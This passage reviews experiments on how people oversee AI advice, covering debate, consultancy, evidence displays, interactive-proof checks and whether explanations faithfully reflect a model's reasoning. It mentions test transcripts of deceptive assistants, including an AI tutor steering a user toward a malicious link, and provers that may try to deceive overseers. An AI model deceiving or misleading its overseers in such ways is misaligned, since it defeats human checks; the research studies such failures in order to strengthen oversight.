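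| Right advice accepted | 71% | 68% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 35% | 53% |
| Median time per case | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |

Accuracy and rejection of wrong advice rose significantly, while acceptance of right advice fell slightly, but not significantly. These rates imply that d′ rose from about 0.17 to 0.54, so people became better at telling right advice from wrong. The used-car display had only made people more willing to accept advice.

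The AI system favoured American applicants over Asian ones because of a bias in its training data, and 15 of the 48 people who used the full system noticed. One of them asked the chatbot why an applicant's country should matter.

The result comes from very few cases. Each person judged only four applicants, and Ma and colleagues chose them because they were hard for both people and the AI system. The system was right on about half of them, so the figures for wrong advice come from about two applicants. On ordinary cases, the system was right 80 per cent of the time. If people accepted and rejected advice at the same rates on those cases, discussion would raise their accuracy only from about 64 to 65 per cent, well below the system's 80 per cent.

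Discussion also took seven times as long as reading advice with an explanation. People who used the full system trusted it less than the comparison group trusted its own system, and they were less satisfied than people who worked alone. A nurse might reasonably spend four minutes on one patient whose case is unclear, but not on every patient at every check.

### Correcting the AI system's parts

A concept bottleneck model makes several intermediate judgements in terms that people understand, then calculates its answer from those judgements. A system for the ward might first judge whether a patient's breathing is laboured and whether their circulation is poor, then combine these judgements into a risk rating. A nurse who disagrees with one of the judgements can change it and see how the rating changes.

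*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* summarises an experiment by Furby and colleagues (2025) on this kind of model. When people could see the intermediate judgements, they agreed with the model more but did not become more accurate. Their agreement tracked the model's performance only when they could also change those judgements. This may be because people who can change a judgement have more reason to check it.

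Changing an intermediate judgement doesn't change the system's weights, just as recounting a patient's breaths doesn't. Suppose the nurse's patient has an average breathing rate on record instead of the true one, and the AI system gives a figure of 0.15 when the right figure is 1.15. Entering the true rate raises the system's figure to 0.55, which removes 0.40 of the error. The nurse could fix the remaining 0.60 only if the software also let her change how much breathing rate contributes.

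#### Subtasks and likely answers

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared a version of this approach with a simpler one. They used difficult questions on subjects from science to reading comprehension, and transcripts that people had to judge for whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. From each set, they chose the questions on which the language model GPT-5-mini was least confident.

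Some participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. Others saw the question divided into subtasks, about nine on average. The model had answered all of them, but people had to give their own answers to the ones where its confidence was below 80 per cent, which was about a fifth. The model then combined all the answers into a final one. The accuracy of individual responses was:

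| | No AI help | Two likely answers | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |
| All questions | 28.4% | 38.3% | 26.3% |

The only significant change from having no AI help was the rise from 43.5 to 60.9 per cent when people saw two likely answers and the model was right. When the model was wrong, people who saw its likely answers still adopted one of them 61 per cent of the time. They also tended to favour the first answer listed, even when the second was correct.

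Subtasks didn't produce this one-sided gain, but they didn't help people overcome the model's errors either. Xu and colleagues describe an interface that showed people the model's proposed answer to every subtask, but not its answer to the whole question. This contradicts their suggestion that people relied on the model less because they answered the subtasks without seeing its answers. The experiment is therefore a poor test of independent judgement, particularly because the model, not the person, put the final answer together.

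It does show that accuracy depends heavily on the choice of parts. Subtasks worked fairly well on questions that required several separate facts. When the researchers took the majority answer of the people who saw each question, the subtask method got 11 of 20 such questions right, compared with 9 for people without help and 6 for the model alone. But on the 17 transcripts of possibly deceptive assistants, the subtask method got none right, compared with 9 for people without help and 14 for the model alone.

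In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model divided the question into ten subtasks about gardening topics such as weeds and keeping cats away, and none covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The model was also confident about nearly all the subtasks in these transcripts, so it passed very few to people. Its confidence in its answers to the deception questions was almost useless for telling which were right.

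A ward's software could fail in the same way. If it compares the nurse's judgement with the AI system's only on breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, it leaves out how the patient looks. She may then settle every difference on the screen and overlook the reason she was worried. People need a way to add a part that the AI system has left out.

### Structure or independent judgement

Seeing the AI system's parts didn't help people catch its errors in the used-car experiment, and answering first gave only limited protection in the other studies. Ma and colleagues' system combined the two and did much better, but it is hard to tell why. Their comparison group also answered first, so an independent overall answer can't explain the difference. Judging the parts may have helped, but the chatbot's arguments, the AI system's ability to revise its figures or the extra three minutes of thought may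 have helped too.

The sliders may also have helped for a reason unrelated to the AI system. The software added up each person's figures, so it combined them the same way every time. People who predict an overall chance directly have to do this in their heads, and lens model research suggests they do it inconsistently. A group that used the sliders but saw no advice would show how much of the gain came from this added consistency.

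An experiment on contrastive explanations comes closer to separating structure from independent judgement. A contrastive explanation gives the reasons for one answer over another the person might have expected, and leaves out the reasons that apply to both. For the nurse, it would deal only with breathing rate. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had 628 people choose exercise recommendations. Some saw an ordinary explanation of the AI system's choice. Others saw an explanation comparing that choice with the one a second model predicted a typical person would make. Another group made their own choice first, then saw an explanation comparing the AI system's choice with theirs.

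People who saw the AI system's choice compared with a predicted choice became better at the task without AI than people who saw ordinary explanations, and their decisions with AI were no less accurate. People who first made their own choice did not differ significantly from this group in accuracy or learning, which suggests that the content of the comparison mattered more than committing to an answer. But if the experiment's five groups were about equal in size, it could reliably detect only differences of about a third of a standard deviation or more, so it may have missed a smaller effect of answering first. People seemed to learn less when the explanation compared the AI system's choice with a random alternative, though the difference was only marginally significant.

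These results measure skill and overall accuracy, not whether people catch errors. Contrastive explanations also pose a particular risk for an overseer, because they explain why the AI system's choice is better than the person's and, as the paper's title suggests, treat the person's likely choice as a misconception. In the nurse's case, the AI system would argue that she takes fast breathing too seriously, when the system itself has misjudged it. A safer version would make the case for both her figure and the system's.

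Structure and independent judgement may also work best together. Suppose the nurse sees the AI system's figure of 0.40 for breathing rate before writing down her own, and moves halfway towards it, entering 0.80 instead of 1.20. The difference is now only 0.40, so software that highlights differences of 0.5 or more would show no disagreement. To be useful, a comparison of parts has to use the figures she chose before she saw the system's.

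An experiment could test whether people benefit from judging each cue themselves or from comparing their judgements with the AI system's. Everyone would rate each patient before seeing any advice. Half would give only an overall rating, and half would also judge each cue. Within each half, some would then see only the AI system's overall rating, and others would also see its figure for every cue. Everyone would need to spend about the same time on each patient, and the researchers would need enough wrong ratings to measure separately how well people catch errors. If judging the cues helped even when people never saw the AI system's figures for them, the benefit would come from more careful independent judgement. If it helped only when people could compare the two sets of figures, the benefit would come from the comparison.

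Even if the comparison helps, a nurse who knows that the disagreement is about breathing rate still needs a reason to believe that 1.20 is closer to the truth than 0.40.

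## Written reasons, evidence and opposing arguments

The AI system could give the nurse a written reason. It might write that patients who breathe fast but have stable blood pressure are usually anxious or in pain, and that few of them deteriorate. An argument like this may contain facts she didn't know. It may also be wrong and still persuade her, because a system that writes well can make a convincing case for a 3 or a 7.

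The danger is greatest when the system knows more than the overseer. Someone who knows the subject can compare an argument with what she already knows. Someone who doesn't can only go by how good it seems, and this tells her nothing if the system argues equally well for right and wrong answers. If she knows that the system is right three times in four, she already has odds of 3 to 1 in favour of its answer before she reads a word. She needs the argument to help her recognise the other quarter of cases. (Whether it also describes how the system really reached its answer is a separate question.)

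### Consultancy, open consultancy and debate

Researchers in scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems by people or weaker AI systems, have developed several experiments to study this problem. They usually call the overseer a judge.

| | Who argues | Score of a judge who always agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | One expert, for an answer the experimenters assign, which is wrong half the time | 50% |
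| Open consultancy | One AI system, for the answer it prefers | The same as the AI system's |
| Debate | Two experts, for opposing answers | Not applicable, since the experts disagree |

In consultancy, the side the expert argues gives no clue to the truth, so the experiment tests whether people can tell a good argument for a right answer from a good argument for a wrong one. Open consultancy is closer to ordinary use of AI, and tests whether people do better than they would by always agreeing with the expert. Debate tests Geoffrey Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, an opponent should expose the flaws in a false argument even when the judge could not have found them alone.

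The first experiments gave mixed results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let the experts read a text that the judge could not see. Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, where consultants caused many of the mistakes by obscuring the relevant evidence. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the experts. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate, but more persuasive debaters helped judges find the truth.

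The experts in these later experiments could see a text that contained the answer, an advantage that an AI system may not have on a ward. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues removed this advantage in 2024, AI judges that read debates did not consistently do better than AI judges that answered directly.

### Questioning a model about its answer

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could improve on open consultancy. In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a probability for each of a question's two possible answers, questioned a language model freely, and then gave final probabilities. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked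 it directly. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation.

Participants were right 55 per cent of the time before the conversation and 71 per cent afterwards, still below the model's 75 per cent. Those who had read both arguments were right 73 per cent of the time afterwards and the others 69 per cent, but chance could explain the difference. Telling some participants that good questioning could earn them a £6 bonus had no significant effect either.

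When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate than people who had not. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than their main results. This result is compatible with the lack of an overall advantage, because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. Even a gain of 20 percentage points on those would add only five points to overall accuracy.

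Reading both arguments may have helped mainly by making people more cautious. The odds they gave to the model's answer typically rose about threefold, compared with fivefold for the other group, and there was no clear sign that they had become better at raising the odds more when the model was right than when it was wrong. But general caution would tend to reduce accuracy when the model was right, and the researchers found no matching loss.

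The caution made people's probability estimates less accurate. The group that had not read both arguments did better on a standard score for such estimates, because they were more confident in a model that was right three times out of four.

People reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues read these conversations to find out why. In 20 of them, the model had at some point supported the right answer, so people needed only to believe it. In 40, people had caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the right answer from several of its replies, or both. Questioning therefore exposed about a fifth of the model's errors. The researchers warn that questioning would probably fail with a model that was consistently mistaken or skilled at deception.

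### Researching an answer after reading it

Participants in that study had about seven minutes per question and could not look anything up. In the second study, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. They gave a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's argument for its own answer, and gave new probabilities. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave final probabilities. GPT-4's answers were again right three quarters of the time. Half the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its argument.

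The research questions didn't help. People who had them were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for people without them. Among the first 67 participants, those with the research questions did slightly but significantly worse. This difference disappeared among the next 39, who earned $15 for nearly every right answer. Experts judged that only about 40 per cent of the research questions were likely to help a non-expert, so better ones might have helped.

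After roughly 16 hours of searching each, participants scored no better on average than the 75 per cent they would have got by agreeing with GPT-4 every time.

After searching, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer than they had been just after reading it, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. A wrong argument can contain many true statements, and people may count each one they confirm as support for the conclusion. The nurse could confirm that anxiety makes people breathe fast, but this would not show that her patient is anxious.

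The experiment doesn't rule out another explanation. GPT-4 may have been wrong on questions where the easiest web pages to find were misleading, and people might have become confident in the wrong answer without ever seeing GPT-4's. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare people who search before reading the AI's answer with people who search afterward.

An extra group of ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They were also right 73 per cent of the time on average, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, and two scored 50 and 58 per cent. Seeing GPT-4's answer first may have pulled both good and bad participants towards its own score of 75 per cent. This is only a possibility, because the extra group was small and the researchers had recruited it separately.

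### When people know something the model doesn't

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. They suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found a pattern that doesn't fit this suggestion well. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6). In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination had been exposing errors, one might expect longer conversations to produce more right answers.

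A much simpler strategy, like that of the students in the dot experiment, could have produced at least part of the gain. Suppose a model gets 65 out of 100 questions right, including 20 of the 30 that a person knows the answers to. If she answers those 30 herself and accepts the model's answers to the other 70, she will get 75 right without judging any arguments. But if a better model gets 29 of her 30 right, the same strategy adds only one correct answer.

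The link between conversation length and accuracy doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because difficult questions may lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The strategy also can't explain everything, since participants did better than the model on questions about a text too, where conversation length had no relation to accuracy. Still, people's own knowledge probably accounts for some of the original result, and this advantage shrinks as models learn more. A nurse who can see that her patient looks grey has the same kind of advantage, which will last only as long as the AI system has no information about how patients look.

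### A debate experiment with human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without giving the debaters a hidden text. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic passenger aircraft in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it supported research into such aircraft and then decided they weren't viable.

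Each participant chose a statement and rated their confidence, then read a debate between two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy version, one copy defended one of the statements and answered the participant's questions.

The researchers recorded each person's first choice and kept a rough balance between people who began with true and false beliefs about the general topic, so that debate could mislead people as well as correct them. They also reversed the order of the debaters in half the debates and excluded people who failed an attention check. Each person judged only one debate, and the researchers told them not to look anything up.

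Altogether, 507 people took part in five versions of the experiment, but the main comparison depends on 172 of them. The numbers of people who changed their minds follow from the published percentages:

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Wrong at first, then right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Right at first, then wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
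| Average confidence before | 58% | 57% |
| Average confidence after | 68% | 73% |

The consultant changed people's minds easily, but moved them to a wrong answer about as often as to a right one. Debate corrected roughly a third of the people who started out wrong and misled only about a tenth of those who started out right. It seems to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, not just made them more willing to change their minds. Consultancy raised confidence more than debate did, but didn't improve accuracy.

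The comparison between the groups is less reliable than the improvement within the debate group. The debate group started out ten points less accurate, so it had more room to improve. The gap in final accuracy was only about nine points, which chance could easily produce in groups of this size. Carro and colleagues also ran the versions as separate experiments with different rates of pay, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

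The usual gain is probably smaller than 16 points. In two of the other versions, people answered the same question before and after a debate and then discussed it, either with one another or with AI systems. Among these people and the main debate group, 324 in all, accuracy rose from 48 to 59 per cent after the debate. The discussions added little or nothing. In another version, people read a debate about one question and then answered a related one. They were right 58 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

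People's confidence after a debate was a useful guide to whether they were right. In a combined sample from two of the versions, people were right in 61 per cent of all judgements and in 74 per cent of those they made with a confidence of at least 75. When the researchers grouped people in threes and gave more weight to confident votes, accuracy rose from 46 to 65 per cent after debate. A hospital could therefore accept confident judgements after a debate and send the rest to someone else.

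#### Human and AI judges

The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent.

These judges began knowing far more than the people did, so most had less to gain. To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to begin with either true or false beliefs about each topic, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50 per cent. Two of the five commercial models then improved significantly, GPT-4o by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10, while the other three barely changed. People also gained about 10 points across the three debate versions, so the contrast in the paper's title depends partly on which AI judge is used. A hospital still couldn't assume that debate would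 help an AI judge just because it helps human judges.

#### Debate compared with simply asking

After reading a debate, people were still wrong about four times in ten. They would probably have done much better by asking Claude Opus 4.5 which statement was true and accepting its answer. The five commercial models that Carro and colleagues chose as weaker judges got between 85 and 93 per cent of the answers right before any debate.

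The experiment by Carro and colleagues therefore shows that the truth can have an advantage in a debate, but it didn't test open consultancy, so it can't show that debate is better than that method. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with another method than with open consultancy from a leading model. Debate would be most valuable where an overseer has reason to doubt the system's preferred answer, for instance because the system might be deceptive or is known to perform poorly on a certain kind of patient.

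### Reasons for several answers without a debate

Showing reasons for several answers is simpler than holding a debate, but it may lack what makes debate effective. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions related to AI safety, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. In one condition, people saw up to three possible answers from a version of Claude Sonnet, each with a short justification. The screen listed the answers in random order, without showing which one the model preferred.

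On questions the model had got wrong by itself, the majority answer of three people was right 36.7 per cent of the time without help and 20.6 per cent with the list. On questions the model had got right, accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher with the list. Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5 per cent without the list to 61.7 per cent with it.

When the list contained the right answer but the model preferred a wrong one, few of the people who picked an answer from the list picked the right one. Only 11 per cent did on questions about whether an AI system was lying, and 16 per cent on questions about alignment and values. People seem to have found the model's preferred answer the most convincing even though they didn't know which it was. Perhaps the model justified that answer best, or made mistakes that people also tend to make.

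Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison was observational, so the list may not have caused the whole difference. But the result conflicts with Recchia and colleagues' finding that arguments for both answers helped. This may be because a list of justifications contains no criticism. In a debate, each side has to answer the other's objections, and in Recchia and colleagues' study people could question the model about both arguments. A nurse who read separate justifications for a 3 and a 7 might learn only which one the AI system had written better.

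### Evidence without a verdict

An AI system can also help by finding evidence and leaving the conclusion to the overseer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. People judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. For each sentence, an AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Its verdicts were right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences, compared with 80.6 per cent for the majority verdict of several people working without it.

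But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the fact-checker 60.5 per cent. Leaving only these sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. The researchers then tried ten ways of using the fact-checker's output to help people. People relied on the fact-checker too much when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. When they saw only search results and quotations, they did better where the fact-checker was right and no worse where it was wrong.

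With this evidence, overall accuracy reached 91.3 per cent, which implies that people were right on about 85 per cent of the 280 difficult sentences. The benefit disappeared as practice made people better at the task without help. By then, help that pushed them towards a verdict was making them less accurate.

The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second study also had plenty of evidence, since they could search the whole web, but it didn't help them improve on GPT-4. They had read its verdict before they began searching, while people who saw only quotations could form their own view first. This order may explain the different results, but the tasks also differed. An ordinary reader can check a factual sentence against a quotation more easily than they can check a point of contract law.

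#### Evidence alongside an explanation

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 participants eight claims each, including one about whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants saw an AI system's verdict and its certainty, and could open two documents on which the verdict was based. They then had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or ask for more research. The verdict was wrong for half the claims.

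One group received no further explanation. Another read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read an explanation of what had made the system more or less certain.

| | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The small differences between the groups could have been due to chance. Discrimination (d′), calculated with the signal detection formulas, was about 1.0 in all three groups, higher than in most of the experiments described so far. People reported using the evidence in 68 per cent of their decisions, more often than any other source of information.

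Every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. Participants could also ask for more research when they were unsure, which an overseer who must decide at once cannot do. The results for wrong advice depend on only four verdicts.

The experiment shows that people will look at evidence when it is easy to reach. Nearly two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies, people followed links to outside sources between 10 and 28 per cent of the time. Explanations made people less thorough: 83 per cent opened every document when there was no explanation, compared with 55 to 57 per cent when there was one. This had no visible effect on how many wrong verdicts they used.

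Evidence can mislead too. When Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. An AI system that selects the evidence can also leave out whatever contradicts its answer, much as the consultants in Michael and colleagues' experiment often obscured the passages that mattered.

### Checks with known error rates

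An overseer who checks some of the evidence still has to decide when she has checked enough. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives a mathematical answer. In computer science, an interactive proof is a procedure in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover and accepts a claim only after it has passed enough checks. The verifier doesn't need to know how the prover reached its answer, and the guarantee against accepting false claims holds even if the prover is trying to deceive.

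The classical theory assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake. Zhang and colleagues allow for human error, so a check has two error rates:

- *q* is the highest chance that a false claim will pass a check that the person carries out correctly.
- 1 − *c* is the highest chance that the person will carry out the check wrongly.

In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the person gets wrong. It then passes one check with probability 1 − *c*(1 − *q*) and all *n* checks with probability (1 − *c*(1 − *q*))ⁿ. A true claim passes all *n* checks with probability at least *c*ⁿ, provided the AI system always answers the person's questions properly.

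Suppose an AI system has multiplied two large tables of numbers. A quick random test, called Freivalds' check, catches a wrong product at least half the time, so *q* is 0.5. If the person carries out each check correctly 98 per cent of the time, the limits are:

| Checks | Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Lowest chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 98% |
| 3 | 13% | 94% |
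| 5 | 3.5% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 82% |

More checks catch more false claims, but each one also gives the person another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. Checks also take effort, and a tired person makes more mistakes. Zhang and colleagues compare five quick checks with one complete recalculation that takes the same total effort. With the error rates they assume, the quick checks let through at most 3.3 per cent of false claims and the recalculation up to 6.2 per cent. If the recalculation were only half as demanding as they assume, it would also meet their target of 5 per cent.

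The approach works much less well when a false claim is wrong in only one place. Suppose the AI system supports its rating of 3 by stating that all 20 of the patient's blood pressure readings since midnight were normal. The nurse picks one at random and compares it with the monitor's record. If one of the 20 was abnormal, she has a one in twenty chance of picking it, so *q* is 0.95. She would need about 60 random checks to bring the chance of accepting the false statement below 5 per cent, so reading all 20 would be quicker.

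She might prefer to ask about whatever looks suspicious, but the system's answers could steer her away from the problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing such questions with random checks. In the multiplication example, if each check had only a 50 per cent chance of being random, the person would need 11 checks instead of 5 to keep the chance of missing the problem below 5 per cent, because the other questions might catch nothing.

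No people took part in this research, so the human error rates are assumptions. The real rates may be hard to establish, especially for judgements that are less mechanical than comparing two numbers. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judgements of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

The method also needs a claim that is already true or false and that people can test piece by piece. The nurse can check that the blood pressure readings were normal, but she and the AI system disagree about whether normal readings make deterioration unlikely in a patient breathing so fast, and she can't check that in the same way. She would need to know what happened to similar patients. The system could search for them and report how many deteriorated, and she could check a sample. She would have to draw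 the sample from the hospital's own records, because a sample from the system's list wouldn't include any patients the system had left out.

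## Whether the displayed structure is the one the AI used

The nurse can check a claim about blood pressure against the hospital's records, but no record shows why the AI system gave the patient a 3. To learn that, she depends on a display, which might contain weights that a statistician estimated from the system's past ratings, the system's own account of its weights, or the reasoning it wrote before it answered. Researchers call such a display faithful if it describes what produced the answer.

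A display can be faithful even when the judgement it describes is bad, for example because the system puts too much weight on blood pressure. If the display is unfaithful, it might show sensible weights that the system doesn't use, and the overseer would then have no reason to suspect the system's low ratings of patients who breathe fast. It might also show a mistake that the system doesn't make, and the overseer would "correct" ratings that were already right.

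### Weights estimated from behaviour

Suppose breathing rate and heart rate, both measured in standard deviations from the average, have a correlation of 0.9 on some ward. One AI system rates patients by breathing rate alone, and another uses the average of the two readings. If each system applies its rule with perfect consistency, the correlation between their ratings is √((1 + *r*)/2), where *r* is the correlation between the two readings. With *r* at 0.9, this is 0.97, so the systems look almost identical. It would fall to 0.71 if the readings became uncorrelated.

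A display that listed only breathing rate would therefore predict the averaging system's ratings very well, even though it left out half of what the system uses. When cues are this strongly correlated, a close fit to past ratings is weak evidence that a display is faithful.

A regression can separate the two systems, but mainly through patients whose readings differ. At a correlation of 0.9, only about one patient in 40 has readings a standard deviation or more apart, compared with nearly half if the cues were uncorrelated. The regression must also include every relevant cue, because the influence of a missing one will appear as extra weight on the listed cues correlated with it.

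The ambiguity does little harm while breathing and heart rate rise and fall together, but it matters if the ward starts to take patients whose drugs slow the heart. For a patient whose breathing is two standard deviations above average and whose heart rate is average, the system that uses only breathing gives a 2 and the system that averages the two cues gives a 1. A nurse who trusted the one-cue display would expect a 2 from both, so she would be wrong about the averaging system for the patients where she most needed to know how it works.

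### When explanation methods disagree

Correlated cues can also make two charts of the same answer disagree. For example, the system that uses only breathing rate gives a rating of 2 to a patient whose breathing and heart rate are both two standard deviations above average. SHAP reveals the inputs one at a time and averages over the possible orders. The inputs not yet revealed need assumed values, which software can take from patients with similar readings or from any patients on the ward.

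If it uses similar patients, revealing the heart rate first raises the expected rating from 0 to 1.8, because patients with such a fast pulse usually breathe fast too. Revealing the breathing rate then adds only 0.2. In the opposite order, breathing rate adds 2 and heart rate adds nothing. If the software fills the gaps from any patients, heart rate adds nothing in either order. The averages are:

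| Unrevealed inputs come from | Breathing rate | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Similar patients | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Any patients | 2.0 | 0 |

The system never uses heart rate, yet one chart attributes almost half of the rating to it. That chart correctly measures how much each reading would help someone guess the rating, which is different from how much the system uses it. A nurse who suspected a faulty heart monitor might therefore discount the rating for no good reason. The other chart shows what the system uses, but to draw it the software must run the system on combinations of readings that almost no real patient has.

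### A lens-model analysis of language models

Estimated weights can still reveal habits that few people would have guessed. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) applied the lens model to language models that judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Guests wrote half of the 1,600 reviews, which covered 20 Chicago hotels, and paid writers who had never stayed at the hotels wrote the rest. Laubrock described each review by 15 cues, such as length, spatial details and use of first-person pronouns.

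The analysis covered four small open-weight models before and after post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After post-training, all four treated long, detailed reviews as genuine, although length had a correlation of only 0.03 with the truth. They ignored first-person pronouns, the best single cue, which had a correlation of −0.33. Post-training lowered policy similarity with the cues' real weights (G) from 0.83 to 0.26 in Gemma 3 4B but raised it from 0.17 to 0.53 in Qwen3 8B.

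In another task, the models judged whether a person or an AI had written short German chat messages. G was negative in several post-trained models (−0.49 to −0.61), so they tended to use the cues in the wrong direction. Some took long words as a sign of AI writing, although the human messages contained more of them. An overseer who saw these weights without knowing the right answers might well have found them plausible.

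The models' internal states contained better information than their answers suggested. Laubrock trained probes (simple classifiers) on these states, and they separated genuine from fake reviews with a d′ of 2.5 to 3.0, compared with 0.00 to 0.86 for the models' own answers. The probes also weighted the cues almost exactly as they relate to whether a review is genuine, with a G of at least 0.97. This was expected because Laubrock trained them on the right answers. But a display built from a model's internal states could mislead overseers by listing all the right cues when the model's answer ignored them.

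The finding about length has the weakness of any regression on overlapping cues. Long reviews usually contain more detail, so the regression weights alone can't show whether the models responded to length, detail or something else that goes with both. To find out, one would have to lengthen reviews without adding detail and see whether the models' answers changed. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones, at 4 to 12 billion parameters.

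### Asking the AI system for its weights

An overseer can also ask a language model how much weight it gives each cue. Researchers can check the reply only if they know the real weights, so in *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) instilled known weights in the model.

The researchers trained two models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on the choices of 100 imaginary people. In one example, Macbeth chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers set each person's weights for the attributes at random, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The training data included 50 choices per person but not the weights.

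The researchers then had the models make new choices and used regression to estimate the weights they had actually learned. These had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.87 with the intended ones. In separate conversations, where the models could not look back at their choices, the researchers asked how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The correlations between reported and learned weights were:

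| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The figures in the top row compare the original models' replies with the weights the trained models had learned. They show that the trained models were not just guessing what most people would want. The researchers trained the models further on correct reports for half of the imaginary people and tested them on the other half. This training also helped with weights that nobody had put into the models. When the models chose for 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

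A correlation of 0.54 is too low to rely on for a single cue. If weights and reports were roughly normally distributed, a report would correctly show the nurse whether a cue counts for or against an answer about two times in three. At a correlation of 0.75, it would be right about three times in four. The reports may be somewhat better than this, because the regression's estimates of the learned weights also contain errors.

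Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models examined how they decide. Training on the choices may also have taught them to give matching descriptions without doing so. This matters for a hospital that wants to train its own system to report accurately, because it would need correct reports to train on. The experimenters knew the intended weights, but the hospital would have to estimate its system's weights from the system's ratings. If the cues are correlated, that estimate could be wrong, and the hospital might train the system to repeat the mistake.

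### How well people report their own weights

People also have difficulty reporting how they reached a judgement. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of between the weights people report and the weights they use is about 0.80, from an experiment published in 2025. People can even explain choices they did not make. Psychological research has long suggested that people often explain a judgement with a plausible theory of what should have mattered, so their explanation is right only when the theory is right.

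*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what people say they want from AI with what they reward. It uses existing data on 1,396 people, who first rated how important various qualities, such as factual accuracy and creativity, were to them. In later conversations, up to four language models answered each person's opening message, and the person scored every answer. The analysis covers seven qualities and 29,347 answers.

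People who prioritised a quality favoured answers from models that other people saw as strong in that quality, but not answers that scored higher on a text-based measure of it. Features the survey had never mentioned, such as length, formatting and the language of refusals, were at least as closely related to the scores people gave as those text measures. Concrete requests were more informative. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight, and people who asked for longer ones gave it more.

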